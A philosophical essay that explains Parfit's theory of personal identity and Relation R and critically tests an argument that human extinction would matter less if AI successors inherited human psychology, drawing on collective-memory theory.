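# Parfit's Relation R applied to humanity: psychological continuity between humans and AI successors

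## Parfit's view of survival: connectedness, continuity and Relation R

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British philosopher who worked on ethics and personal identity. He argued that what matters in survival is Relation R, his name for a set of links in memory, intention, belief and character between a person now and someone living later. He thought people were mistaken to suppose that what matters is whether they themselves will exist in the future. In ordinary life Relation R and personal identity occur together, since whoever wakes up tomorrow with a person's memories and plans is that same person, but Parfit thought that one could exist without the other.

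The idea could be extended from single lives to humanity. AI successors, meaning AI systems that would carry on civilization in place of humans or beside them, might inherit much of what humans remember, believe and intend. If such psychological links are what matters in a person's survival, perhaps they are also what matters in humanity's survival, and a future without humans would be less of a loss than it seems. Any such argument depends on Parfit's claims about persons, several of which philosophers still dispute.

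### The teletransporter and the question of what matters

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) starts from a story about travel to Mars. A traveller enters a cubicle on Earth and presses a button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell, then transmits the record by radio. Three minutes later the record reaches a machine on Mars, the Replicator, which builds a brain and body exactly like his out of new matter. The man who wakes up there seems to remember the traveller's life up to the moment he pressed the button, and has the same cut on his lip from that morning's shave.

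Some people think this is just a fast way to travel. Others think the traveller dies and a copy takes his place. Both camps can agree on every physical and psychological detail of the story, including that the Replica is exactly like the traveller. They disagree about whether he is the traveller. This is a question about numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing, rather than qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike. Two white billiard balls, for example, can be qualitatively identical but are not numerically identical.

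Parfit's main claim is that the traveller should regard his prospect as about as good as ordinary survival, even if the Replica is somebody else. He says the same of the harder Branch-Line Case, in which the scanner leaves the traveller alive for a few days while the Replica starts his life on Mars.

In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), Parfit uses "what matters in survival" to mean what gives a person a reason for special concern about his own future, whether that future will be good or bad. He does not mean what makes survival good. Someone who expects to be in pain tomorrow can dread it in a way that he cannot dread a stranger's pain, or even his own child's. Parfit gives the example of a man who would choose severe pain on any other day over mild pain on a future Tuesday, though the day of the week is no reason to prefer one pain to another. Most people think that "this pain will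 be mine" is a much better reason for special concern, but Parfit denies that identity justifies such concern.

### Connectedness, continuity and Relation R

Relation R began as a revision of a theory by the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. Locke suggested that memory makes someone the same person as the one who did some past act. As it stands, this suggestion fails because people forget. Parfit, for example, could not remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he had clearly done so.

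Parfit counts other links besides memory, and he lets the links form chains. A direct psychological connection holds when someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or keeps a belief, desire or character trait. Psychological connectedness is the holding of these direct connections, and it comes in degrees. A person today might have several thousand connections to a person yesterday, or only one. Connectedness is strong when there are enough connections over a day. Parfit sets the threshold at half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people, but he does not treat this as an exact boundary because he thinks no precise definition of "enough" would be plausible. Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

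Unlike continuity, strong connectedness is not transitive. A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, it also holds between X and Z. Take three stages of one life, with Z the earliest and X the latest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Y's mind contains 1,000 memories, intentions, beliefs and traits, and that 500 shared items are enough for strong connectedness. Y got 600 of these items from Z and acquired the other 400 later. X keeps 600 of Y's items, so Y is strongly connected to both Z and X. But X may have kept all 400 of the newer items and only 200 of those from Z, too few for X and Z to be strongly connected. Over further stages, the overlap with Z can shrink to nothing.

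Continuity requires only that each neighbouring pair in the chain pass the test, so it holds between X and Z however few direct connections they have. In Parfit's (1973) everyday example, a man who has forgotten an earlier day has no direct connections of memory to himself on that day, but he may still have continuity of memory with it through the days between. Because identity is transitive, only continuity could be a criterion for it. Parfit nonetheless thinks connectedness is more important, and he suggests that people could speak of earlier and later "selves" within a life where the direct connections have weakened.

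Parfit defines Relation R as psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right kind of cause. He also makes the separate and more controversial claim that any cause will do, so a radio signal to Mars could be as good a cause as a living brain. On his account, personal identity consists in Relation R plus the condition that nobody else stands in the same relation to the earlier person.

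*Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) also requires the chains to run in one direction in time. Without that rule, two people who both inherited their memories from one predecessor would count as continuous with each other, through a chain that runs back to the predecessor and then forward to the other person. Johan Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, argues that an account of special concern based on psychological continuity is implausible without the rule, and he also argues against the version with the rule.

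### Quasi-memory and quasi-intention

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, thought Locke's approach circular. On the ordinary concept of memory, people can remember only their own experiences, so calling something a memory already assumes that the person who has it is the person who had the experience. A theory that explains identity by memory therefore assumes what it is meant to explain. Intention raises the same difficulty, because people can intend only their own actions.

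Parfit answers with a wider concept, quasi-memory, which he takes from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. A person has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if he seems to remember having it, someone did have it, and the apparent memory depends causally on that experience in the right kind of way. The experience may have been his own or someone else's. Ordinary memories are quasi-memories of one's own experiences.

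Parfit illustrates the idea with a case in which surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. She wakes with vivid apparent memories of Venice, a city she has never visited. In one of them, lightning forks and strikes both a bell-tower and the funnel of a passing tug-boat. Paul remembers seeing this, and he has kept the newspaper that reported it. Parfit says Jane should not dismiss her apparent memory as a delusion, because she knows, from the inside, part of what it was like to be Paul that day. This does not make her Paul, because Parfit's criterion requires overlapping strands of a great many connections, and Jane has only a few.

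Quasi-intention applies the same idea to future actions. Ordinarily, a man can't get someone else to do something just by intending it; he has to ask, order or persuade them. But suppose that a man is about to divide into two people who will inherit his mind. He can quasi-intend that one of them continue his present career and the other try something new, and each may act on the plan because he has inherited it. Parfit notes that a man torn between duty and desire could not assign the duty to one successor and the pleasure to the other, because the successor with the duty would be just as torn.

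These concepts let Parfit describe the links in a mental life without first assuming that they lie within one life. This is a good answer to Butler, but it depends on the phrase "the right kind of way". Parfit accepts that anyone who uses the definition must be able to specify the right kind of cause without appealing to personal identity.

### Reductionism

Parfit needs impersonal descriptions because he is a reductionist about persons. Reductionism is the view that a person's identity over time just consists in more particular facts, such as the continued existence of a brain and body and the relations between various mental events. On this view, persons exist, but their existence is not a further fact beyond these. Parfit compares a person to a copse. If someone knows that several trees stand together on a hill, telling them that there is a copse there teaches them something about the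 word "copse" but nothing more about the hill.

The opposing view holds that personal identity is a further fact, beyond physical and psychological continuity. In its best-known form, which goes back to Descartes, each person is a soul or "ego", a purely mental thing that exists separately from the brain, the body and the stream of experiences. A more cautious form does not posit souls but still holds that there is a further fact. Parfit thinks that the cautious form is unstable and that only a separately existing entity could supply such a fact.

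Parfit considers belief in souls meaningful and thinks there could have been evidence for it. In his example, a Japanese woman seems to remember life as a Celtic warrior and tells archaeologists where the warrior buried a bronze bracelet. If they found the bracelet in undisturbed earth, and if most people in the world could make similar predictions that proved correct, it would be reasonable to conclude that something other than the brain carries memory from life to life. Nobody has such evidence, and there is plenty to suggest that psychological continuity depends on the brain and can hold to any degree.

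Most people are reductionists about nations. They accept that France exists and that its existence involves nothing more than people living together in certain ways on a territory. Once they know everything those people did, they do not suppose that some deeper fact settles whether the nation survived a conquest. The question of whether it survived may be what Parfit calls empty, meaning that its possible answers are different descriptions of one outcome. People find it hard to believe that the question of their own survival could be empty in the same way.

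### The division argument

Parfit's best-known argument against the importance of identity uses a case of fission, in which one thing divides into two or more later things, each related to the original in the way that ordinarily counts as survival. He adapted the case from David Wiggins and develops it in small steps, most fully in *Reasons and Persons*, in chapters reprinted as *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*.

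A man has a fatally injured body and a healthy brain, while his identical twin has a healthy body and a ruined brain. If surgeons move the man's brain into his twin's body, the man survives; he has received a new body, much as other patients receive a new heart. People have survived strokes and injuries that disabled half of the brain, so a person could also survive if surgeons moved half of his brain into another body and destroyed the rest.

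In another version of the case, there are two such brothers, and the surgeons transplant one half into each. Two people wake up. Each believes that he is the patient, seems to remember the patient's life and has the patient's character. Philosophers commonly call them Lefty and Righty. There seem to be four possible accounts of what happened to the patient.

The original person would have survived if only one transplant had worked, so it is hard to say that he ceased to exist when both did. Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure. It is also hard to say that he is only Lefty or only Righty, because the two halves of his brain are exactly similar and nothing could make him one rather than the other. The remaining option is that he is both, but one person cannot be identical with two different people, and Lefty and Righty look like two people by any ordinary standard. They could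 live at opposite ends of the Earth, meet years later and play tennis without recognizing each other.

On a reductionist view, no hidden truth remains once we know that there are two people, each with half of the patient's brain and each fully psychologically continuous with him. Parfit thinks the best description is that the patient is neither of them, though he regards this as a choice of words. The important question is how the patient should view the operation beforehand. His relation to Lefty is exactly the one he would have had to a sole survivor. That relation would have contained everything that matters, so it still does, and the same is true of his relation to Righty. Since the patient is identical with neither man, or at any rate not with both, identity cannot be what matters. Parfit compares a community in which every child has a twin and a child without siblings would suffer psychological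 harm. Its members come to believe that having a twin is vital, but parents of triplets have no cause for alarm, because what matters is having at least one sibling.

The case is imaginary and may always remain so, since surgeons could probably never divide the lower brain without damaging it. Parfit replies that this obstacle is merely technical, and that one consciousness has already been divided into two streams, which might have seemed impossible in principle. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have cut the fibres that join the two hemispheres. In a simplified version of the tests that followed, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, and is asked in writing which colour he sees. One hand writes "red" and the other writes "blue".

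Bernard Williams, a critic of psychological theories of identity, held that whether a future person is me should depend only on the relation between that person and me, and not on anything trivial. Parfit agrees that this sounds right but observes that identity cannot meet the requirement. Suppose that a nurse drops the second half of the brain on a concrete floor, and the patient wakes up as Lefty. If the nurse had kept hold of it, the patient would not have woken up as anyone, although Lefty would have been no different. Relation R meets Williams's requirement because the patient's relation to Lefty is the same in both cases.

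Parfit (1993) insists that he never assumed in the argument that Relation R is what matters. His premises are that identity can hold only one-to-one and that what matters need not. They imply that identity is not what matters, but they do not establish what does. Lefty and Righty each inherit half of a living brain as well as a mind, so the claim that inheriting the mind would be enough without the brain needs separate support.

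Fusion, the reverse case, bears on whether what matters can come in degrees. Two people become one, who quasi-remembers both their lives but cannot keep all their traits. If one loved red hair and always voted Conservative, while the other hated red hair and always voted Labour, the resulting person is a floating voter indifferent to red hair. Parfit thinks this is neither clearly survival nor clearly death.

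### Gustafsson's repair

Gustafsson (2017), in *The unimportance of being any future person*, distinguishes two readings of "identity is what matters". On the strong reading, I have reason for prudential concern about a particular future person if and only if I am that person. The division argument refutes this, because the patient has reason for concern about both Lefty and Righty but cannot be both. On the weak reading, I have reason for such concern about someone at a future time if and only if I am identical with somebody or other who is alive then. Parfit usually seems to be attacking the weak reading, but his argument does not refute it. As Jens Johansson had noticed, the patient might be identical with one of the two men while it is indeterminate which. He would then be identical with someone alive after the operation, as the weak reading requires.

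Gustafsson's remedy is to let Lefty outlive Righty. Consider a time after Righty's death when Lefty, now Old Lefty, is the only candidate left.

1. Before the operation, the patient has reason for prudential concern about Old Lefty. He would have had it if the surgeons had transplanted only the left half, and the extra years that Righty enjoyed cannot take it away.
2. On the weak reading, the patient must therefore be identical with someone alive at this later time.
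3. Nobody but Old Lefty could be that person, so the patient is Old Lefty.
4. Old Lefty is just Lefty grown older, so the patient is Lefty.
5. Lefty and Righty are different people, so the patient is not Righty.

The verdict is no longer indeterminate, but it is arbitrary, because the patient stood in the same relation to both men when they woke up. Gustafsson adds that Lefty would need to outlive Righty by only a few moments after several decades, and so small a difference could hardly settle who the patient had become. The weak reading must therefore be false too.

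A defender of identity could still claim that we should each be concerned for anyone if it is not false that he is us. Gustafsson grants that this blocks the argument but thinks it abandons the idea that made identity attractive, that prudence is concern for oneself. That seems right, and the repaired argument supports Parfit's conclusion better than his own version did.

### Olson's objection

Parfit presented the unimportance of identity as a consequence of reductionism. Eric Olson (2019), in *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival*, argues that it does not follow from reductionism and that Parfit's argument depends on an assumption he never mentions, a "capacious ontology" of material things. According to this ontology, every region of space and time that is full of matter contains a material thing with exactly those boundaries. One such thing therefore coincides with the patient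 until the operation and with Lefty afterwards, and another coincides with the patient until the operation and with Righty afterwards.

This assumption undermines Parfit's argument, as Harold Noonan (2024) explains in *The Fission Argument for the Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct*. If the capacious ontology is true, then someone who was present before the division is always present after it, whether or not that person is strictly the patient. The division case therefore cannot show that psychological continuity is enough without survival, because someone always survives. It supports only the weaker claim that the patient should care whether someone who coincides with him lives on. Survival would still be what matters, and continuity would matter only because it secures survival.

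Noonan argues that the case fails even without the capacious ontology. He says a person cannot cease to exist merely because his relations to other things change. Nothing happened to Socrates, for example, when Theaetetus grew taller than him. But if someone survives when surgeons transplant one half and destroy the other, then someone must also survive when they transplant both, because the success of the second transplant does nothing to the person who receives the first half. Denying this treats persons like holes, which can disappear because someone lowers the ground around them.

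Noonan's principle is close to the one that Parfit took over from Williams. Parfit concludes that identity cannot satisfy the principle and is therefore unimportant, whereas Noonan concludes that identity must satisfy it and is therefore present in division after all. Parfit has to accept that a person can stop existing because of what happens in another wing of the hospital. He can reply that for a reductionist the only change is in what we may call the relation, but the result is still awkward. Noonan accepts that a patient offered a choice between the two operations would have no good reason to prefer the single transplant. Their disagreement does not affect the judgement that division is about as good as survival, but it casts doubt on Parfit's explanation, that Relation R matters in its own right.

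### Relation R as a ground for concern

Parfit's second argument does not rely on fission. He reasons that if one fact just consists in certain others, only those other facts can have rational or moral importance. Suppose surgeons could graft a partly paralysed man's head onto the healthy body of his twin, whose brain has ceased to function. Some philosophers would say that the resulting person is the twin, and that the man with the paralysed body no longer exists. Even if they are right, Parfit says, the man's ceasing to exist would consist only in the replacement of his body below the neck. That replacement is not important in itself, so neither is his ceasing to exist.

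Mark Johnston calls this an Argument from Below and answers that the small facts can instead matter because they make up the large one. He also argues that if everything consists in facts about fundamental particles, and those facts have no importance in themselves, Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters. Parfit replies that he meant a closer kind of reduction. Anyone who knows the facts about physical and psychological continuity and understands the concept of a person can work out the facts about persons, but nobody could work them out from the movements of particles and a knowledge of English. This reply answers the charge of nihilism, but it also restricts the argument to cases where the higher-level fact only redescribes the lower-level facts. Noonan reports that Olson thinks the capacious ontology plays a role here too.

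Richard Swinburne claimed that if identity consisted only in the continuities, people ought to be indifferent to whether they live or die. Parfit (1982) thinks this claim is too strong. He argues that even believers in a deeper kind of identity must grant that the continuities matter to some degree, because without connections of memory and intention a person could not act, plan or even think.

Parfit was less confident about the emotions involved. In 1995 he admitted that if he knew his Replica would take up his life, he would not look forward to that life. He suspected that this kind of anticipation, which people feel only about their own futures, rests on an illusion about identity and may have no justification. If so, only part of the concern that people used to attach to identity carries over to Relation R, and the rest lapses.

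## The argument carried over from one person to humanity

Philosophers first compared persons with groups to explain persons. In the eighteenth century, David Hume described the mind in *A Treatise of Human Nature* as a system of perceptions that produce, influence and destroy one another, and he thought the best comparison for it was a republic. Government ties a republic's members together, and those members give rise to others who continue the republic. A republic can change its members, and even its laws and constitution, and remain the same one. Hume thought a person can likewise change character without losing his identity, because cause and effect still connect the parts of his mind.

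Parfit used the comparison in 1971, giving "Was England the same nation after 1066?" as an example of a question that has no answer, for reasons that are not puzzling. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) added that we can divide English history into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and post-imperial England, and that where we draw the lines is up to us. He wanted readers to think of their own lives this way. He also offered the comparison as a rough test of who is a reductionist about persons: those who accept that a person's survival, like a nation's, is a matter of degree.

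Nations were a useful comparison because, as Parfit (1982) observed in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, even philosophers who believe in a further fact about persons agree that a nation's survival just consists in continuities of various kinds.

### What carries over from persons to humanity

Reductionism is much easier to accept when the argument is extended from persons to humanity. Parfit needed thought experiments about teletransporters and divided brains to persuade people that personal identity involves no further fact, and many remain unpersuaded. Hardly anyone believes that humanity has a soul, or that someone who knew everything about human beings and their relations would still be missing some deep fact about humanity. Someone who thinks Parfit was wrong about persons can still be a reductionist about humanity.

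But reductionism also achieves less for humanity than it does for persons. In the case of persons, it removes the belief in a further fact, which makes the continuities seem less important. Parfit compared the further fact to the sun and the continuities to the moon by day, which looks faint only because the sun is shining. Once people stop believing in the further fact, the continuities may become the most important thing left. But most people who dread extinction already think that humanity is nothing more than human beings and what goes on between them, so they have no such belief to give up. Reductionism therefore gives them no new reason to care about psychological links in particular.

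Parfit said little about what matters in a nation's survival. The continuities he listed in 1982 are demographic, territorial, cultural and political. Cultural continuity depends partly on people passing on what they believe, but none of the four is Relation R. Suppose a plague kills everyone in a small country, and foreigners who have long studied its language, laws and literature settle there and carry them on. Territorial, cultural and political continuity largely hold, and we might well say that the country still exists. The people dying of the plague might take some comfort in this, but it would be strange to tell them that it averts most of what is bad about the plague.

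Parfit argued that if a nation is nothing more than its citizens, it is less plausible to treat the nation as having rights or being owed duties, and more plausible to attend to the citizens as people. He imagined that we can help only one of two nations, and that the one we can help most had the more fortunate history. Most people would not let mankind suffer more so that its suffering could be divided more equally between national histories. If we think about humanity in the same way, we care about how individual humans' lives go, and humanity's continuities matter only so far as they affect someone. Parfit allowed that a person could still give supreme importance to membership of a nation, but he thought that reductionism made this harder to support.

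The phrase "what matters" is also hard to apply to humanity. Parfit meant whatever gives a person a reason for special concern about his own future. Hume, too, wrote of the concern we have for our own past and future pains and pleasures, and he was writing about persons, not republics. It is unclear whose special concern is at stake when humanity is what survives, unless humanity is a subject that can look ahead to its own future.

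Parfit rejected the idea that mankind is a "super-person". The philosopher David Gauthier had objected that anyone who aims at the greatest total benefit for mankind must suppose this. Parfit replied that utilitarians have this aim but need not hold the belief, which he considered absurd. He did say that "people are like nations", but he meant that neither exists over and above its parts, whereas those who say "nations are like people" usually think that both do.

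Someone who extends Parfit's argument can avoid the super-person by comparing humanity with a person as a reductionist understands persons. The two are then alike in form, since each consists in relations between parts, and those relations come in degrees. When Parfit compared the successive selves within a life to successive generations, he warned against drawing moral conclusions from this kind of likeness, because relations with the same form can differ in content and therefore differ morally. For instance, it may make sense to think that we inherit our parents' commitments, but no sense to think that we deserve punishment for all their crimes. His concern was careless inferences from generations to selves, but the warning applies equally to inferences from selves to humanity.

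### The extended argument

Parfit did not make the argument about humanity, and philosophers have seldom stated it in full. It concerns replacement, where AI successors continue and humans no longer exist, rather than an outcome where humans live on but lose their influence. A reconstruction from Parfit's claims about persons might go as follows.

1. Humanity's persistence over time consists in more particular facts, with no further fact beyond them.
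2. Among these facts, the ones that matter are psychological links: the connections of memory, belief, intention and character, and the chains they form.
3. Such links can run from humans to AI successors.
4. It does not matter in itself what causes the links, or whether the minds they join are made of neurons or silicon.
5. Therefore, replacement with enough psychological continuity would lack much of what makes extinction bad.

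Premise 1 is close to what Parfit said about nations. The later discussion of whether "Would humanity survive?" is an empty question covers whether the premise is true and what follows if it is.

Premise 2 applies to humanity what Parfit said about persons, and it is the largest step in the argument. It depends partly on whether humanity can have memories, beliefs and intentions at all, and on whether the links between one individual and the next are strong enough to count. It also matters that connectedness fades over long periods, because Parfit thought connectedness more important than continuity, and an unbroken chain could lead to successors who share nothing with anyone alive today.

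Premise 3 is partly a factual claim, and the evidence is covered in the discussion of what AI systems take over from human minds. Premise 4 combines two claims, that any cause would do and that any kind of material would do. Parfit held the first. But the traveller's Replica has an ordinary living brain, so his story supports the view that it doesn't matter which atoms a mind is made of, and leaves open whether a different kind of material would do as well. The discussion of whether it matters how the inheritance comes about covers both claims.

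The conclusion follows from the four premises only if extinction is bad in large part because what matters in humanity's survival would be lost. Extinction might instead be bad mainly because billions of people would die, or because later generations would never live, and psychological links to AI systems would not obviously make up for either. The later discussion of whether continuity would make replacement matter less deals with this assumption. The case in which humans and AI successors exist side by side is a further test because it resembles Parfit's division case, where one person has two continuers.

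### Three readings

The word "humanity" in these premises is ambiguous, and so is the phrase "psychological links". There are at least three ways to read them.

On the collective reading, humanity itself has the memories, beliefs and intentions that are linked over time. Suppose the world's governments commit humanity to a five-hundred-year plan to clean up nuclear waste. Humans die out after three hundred years, and AI successors complete the work because they have inherited the plan. If humanity can have intentions, this is a case of quasi-intention, with one agent forming the intention and another carrying it out. The reading requires some sort of group mind, though not a soul of humanity, and so comes close to treating humanity as a super-person.

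On the person-to-person reading, the links connect the mental states of different individuals, and humanity is only the network of these links. For example, a teacher persuades a pupil of a theory, the pupil defends it in a book, and an AI system trained on the book comes to rely on the theory in its work. This doesn't require any of them to be the same person, or any group to have a mind.

Parfit described imaginary beings among whom this web would be very dense. They fuse in pairs every autumn and divide every spring, and each quasi-remembers the lives of the beings who fused to produce it. Their lines of descent soon overlap, and eventually everyone alive may be psychologically continuous with everyone who lived before a certain date. It would be natural for these beings to think that what matters in survival belongs to the whole population. Human children, by contrast, do not seem to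 remember their parents' experiences from the inside, though they grow up with many of their parents' beliefs and habits.

On the individual reading, particular humans would survive as AI systems. The standard example is mind uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of someone's brain. The uploaded person is related to the original much as the Replica is to the traveller. The philosophers Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça have proposed AI successors as an insurance policy against extinction. Erler (2024) comments in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* that if people were psychologically continuous with such successors, "We could, paradoxically, survive human extinction!"

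Each reading makes some of the premises easy to accept and others hard, and the argument looks stronger than it is when someone slides between them. A persuasive speaker might put it like this:

> Humanity, like a nation, consists only of certain continuities. Parfit argued that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. AI systems learn from what we have written, so they are continuous with us. Humanity would therefore live on through them in the way that matters.

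The first sentence is about a collective. The second relies on thought experiments in which a single person faces an operation or a journey, and it is plausible because each of us can imagine being the patient. The third is about bits of thought passing from many individuals into a machine. The conclusion is about the collective again.

If the speaker keeps to one reading throughout, at least one step becomes doubtful. The individual reading gives premise 2 its best support, but premise 3 then requires AI systems that continue the minds of particular people, and training on text is nothing like copying a brain. The person-to-person reading makes premise 3 much more plausible but removes most of the support for premise 2. A teacher may be glad that a pupil will carry on her work, yet she does not look forward to the pupil's pleasures as her own, and Parfit's arguments about division and teletransportation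 give her no reason to. The collective reading fits the conclusion best, since it concerns humanity as such, but it needs a defence of group minds before premise 2 can be stated.

Suppose an AI system learns from the writings of a million people and takes 50 items from each. It might then hold more human beliefs and plans than any human ever has. But under the invented threshold of 500 shared items, it would have only a tenth of the connections needed for strong connectedness with any one of those people, and learning from more people would not bring it any closer. On the person-to-person reading a great deal is inherited, but on the individual reading nobody has survived.

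### Who has come near to asserting it

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) gives the clearest example. In September 2025, the journalist Sigal Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium in New York on the idea of a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. She was admitted on condition that she quoted only the keynote speakers by name. Over drinks on a hotel balcony afterwards, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told her that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" humans not surviving at all. In Samuel's paraphrase, his reason was that AIs have been trained on human text, so in some sense the human spirit will live on.

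Others at the event reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Dan Faggella, the AI market researcher who organized it, described consciousness as a flame and humanity as a torch that carries it, perhaps not the best one. His argument concerns the value of what successors would experience and do. It does not depend on continuity, because it would apply equally to conscious machines that had inherited nothing from human minds. A biologist in the group hoped humans would merge with AI, and expected only a select few to make it through. This is closer to the individual reading, and even a successful merger would offer nothing to the people left out.

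Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award, has likened AI systems to children. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. His answer resembles the part of premise 4 about what successors are made of. The comparison with children also suggests some link between generations, but parents do not ordinarily think that having children makes their own deaths unimportant, let alone that it would excuse the children for killing them.

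Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates two groups that journalists tend to conflate. Some people accept AI as an heir distinct from humanity. Many more, in Torres's view, also expect posthumans to take over from our species but want them to be transformed versions of ourselves, created by merging with machines or uploading our minds. Torres opposes both groups and thinks the label "AI successionism" hides how much they have in common. The distinction is still useful here because Parfit's arguments about persons apply directly to those who hope to upload themselves, since they rely on the individual reading, but not directly to those content with a separate heir.

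The researcher on the balcony belongs with those who accept a separate heir, and his remark comes closer than the others to the full argument because he gave inheritance as his reason. Training on human text corresponds to premise 3, and his being content with extinction corresponds to the conclusion. But the argument depends on what "the human spirit" means. If it means the ideas and stories that humans share, training may well preserve much of it. But a large library would too, and few people would be content with extinction because the books survived. If it means the minds of particular people, the text holds only traces of those who wrote and almost nothing of everyone else. He could reply that a library only stores what people thought, whereas an AI system can act on it and take it further. That difference makes the AI a better heir than the library, but it does not show that having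 an heir is anything like surviving.

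## Whether humanity can have memories, beliefs and intentions

On the collective reading, humanity itself remembers, believes and intends. Everyday talk is weak evidence for this. People say that humanity has forgotten the lessons of a war, knows how to treat malaria or means to reach Mars, though they also say that the market is nervous. But sociologists and philosophers have theories of what it takes for a group to remember, believe or intend. Most of these theories concern families, courts and committees, and humanity might meet the conditions for one state but not for another.

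### Collective memory

*Invention of Memory* (Erll, 2025) traces the study of group memory to the 1920s, and in particular to the French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs and the German art historian Aby Warburg. Earlier writers had supposed that peoples inherit a "racial memory" biologically. *Collective Memory and Cultural Identity* (Jan Assmann, 1995) reports that both men rejected this idea and turned to culture instead. Their cultural account leaves open whether AI successors could inherit humanity's memory, which a biological account would have ruled out.

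Halbwachs knew that "group memory" sounds odd, because memory seems to need a person's body and brain. In *Historical Memory and Collective Memory* he suggests that remembrances can be organized around one person, who sees them from his own viewpoint, or spread across a group, for which each is a partial image. This is less than a group mind, because in the late writings that Olick, Vinitzky-Seroussi and Levy (2011) reprint in *The Collective Memory Reader*, Halbwachs says that "it is individuals as group members who remember". The group makes their remembering possible. We easily recall what the people around us also know, but we struggle to recall what only we know. Halbwachs thinks we struggle because we have lost regular contact with the groups that carry those memories.

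Halbwachs denies that humanity has a collective memory. "There is no universal memory," he writes, because every collective memory needs the support of a group with limits in space and time. Historians can cover the whole species only by standing outside every group and detaching events from the people who remembered them. Collective memory also reaches back no further than an average human lifetime, and usually much less. When one period loses interest in the period before, Halbwachs says there are now two groups, rather than one group that has forgotten part of its past. He compares them to two tree stumps that touch at their ends without forming one plant. He also compares society to a thread of intertwined fibres, which is closer to Parfit's overlapping chains, but a society can be continuous in this way without any of its members remembering its distant past.

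Jan Assmann, an Egyptologist, and Aleida Assmann, a literary scholar, widened the theory. In *Communicative and Cultural Memory* (2008), Jan Assmann calls Halbwachs's kind of memory "communicative memory". People pass it on in everyday conversation, without specialists, and it spans about 80 to 100 years, or three to four generations. Cultural memory is kept in texts, rites, monuments and festivals. It can reach back thousands of years to fixed points such as a people's founding events, but only if institutions and trained specialists maintain it. In traditional Rwanda, specialists had to memorize the scripts of eighteen royal rituals, and the penalty for a mistake could be death. The anthropologist Jan Vansina found a gap between the two in the African oral societies he studied. People knew a good deal about the last three generations and about the origin of the world, but very little about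 anything in between.

Halbwachs probably thought that memory turns into history once it hardens into texts and monuments. Assmann admits that "memory" may no longer be an apt metaphor at that point, but he thinks it is, because groups still draw their sense of who they are from these texts and monuments. He takes memory to be knowledge that people have about their own past, as individuals or as members of a group. He grants that groups do not literally "have" a memory, but says that they make one for themselves out of reminders.

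Humanity probably has little cultural memory in this sense. Assmann describes memory as local and specific to a group and its values, while knowledge tends to be universal. Much of what people everywhere share, such as the periodic table or the germ theory of disease, is knowledge and not part of any group's story about itself. Better candidates for shared memory are the moon landings, which people in many countries speak of as something "we" did, and Hiroshima, which they speak of as something that must not happen to "us" again. But such cases are few and compete with national versions of the same events. Cultural memory also separates those who belong from those who do not, and humanity has had no outsiders to define itself against. AI systems might become the first. They could then know human history perfectly without having it as a memory, unless they came to regard the human past as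 their own.

### An archive nobody reads

Hardly anyone looks at most of what humanity has written down. In *Canon and Archive*, Aleida Assmann distinguishes the canon, the few works and events that people continue to teach, perform and commemorate, from the archive, which holds what people preserve but do not use. She compares the canon to the paintings on a museum's walls and the archive to those in its cellar. The archive lies on the border between remembering and forgetting. Its contents are available but inert, because nobody interprets them.

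Whether such an archive counts as a memory depends on what surrounds it. A sleeping woman still remembers her wedding, in the sense that she could recall it if someone woke her and asked. A hospital might remember a patient whose file nobody has opened for ten years, if the staff know how to find the file and would do so if the patient returned. The memory then belongs to the hospital as a working whole. Without the staff, the files would be like the traces in a dead man's brain. Jane quasi-remembers Paul's storm in Venice only because the copied traces are in a working brain, and they would be nobody's memories if they were merely stored somewhere.

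People can also preserve a text for centuries without remembering what is in it. Assmann mentions the Irish monks who copied and stored classical books, though the books were not part of their tradition and they made no use of them. Later readers could take the books up again, but it is less clear that this revives a memory. In *From The Collective Memory*, Halbwachs doubts that French society in 1830 regained any living contact with the time of Saint-Simon, a courtier of Louis XIV, through his memoirs, which came out at the beginning of the nineteenth century. In his view, such publications only show us how distant we are from the people in them.

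Reading an archive does not give anyone a quasi-memory either, so nothing in an archive, read or unread, amounts to remembering an experience from the inside. Someone who reads Saint-Simon learns that somebody else was at Versailles and perhaps imagines it vividly, but he does not seem to remember it himself, whereas Jane does seem to remember the storm.

Personal memory may be less private than this suggests. In another essay, *Communicative and Cultural Memory*, Jan Assmann says that autobiographical memory is partly a story we construct in conversation with others. A man's memory of his fifth birthday may owe more to his mother's account than to anything he saw. But he still experiences the story as part of his own past, whereas humanity has no single subject who experiences its past in this way. Billions of people can recall the 2020 pandemic from their own experience, but their memories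 do not combine into a further memory that humanity has.

This alone does not rule out the collective reading, because memory of experiences is only one of the connections Parfit counts. A person who lost all such memories but kept her beliefs, plans and character would still have many connections to her earlier self. Humanity might similarly be connected to its past without such memories.

### What a group believes

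On the simplest theory of group belief, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* calls this the simple summative account and attributes this kind of view to Anthony Quinton. The account clearly gives humanity some beliefs, such as that fire burns and that people die, but it leaves out most of what we mean by human knowledge. Physicists have established that neutrinos have mass, but most people have no opinion about it, so on this account humanity does not believe it. The account is also of little use to the collective reading. If humanity's beliefs are just the beliefs of many individuals, then whatever passes to AI successors passes from individuals, as in the person-to-person reading.

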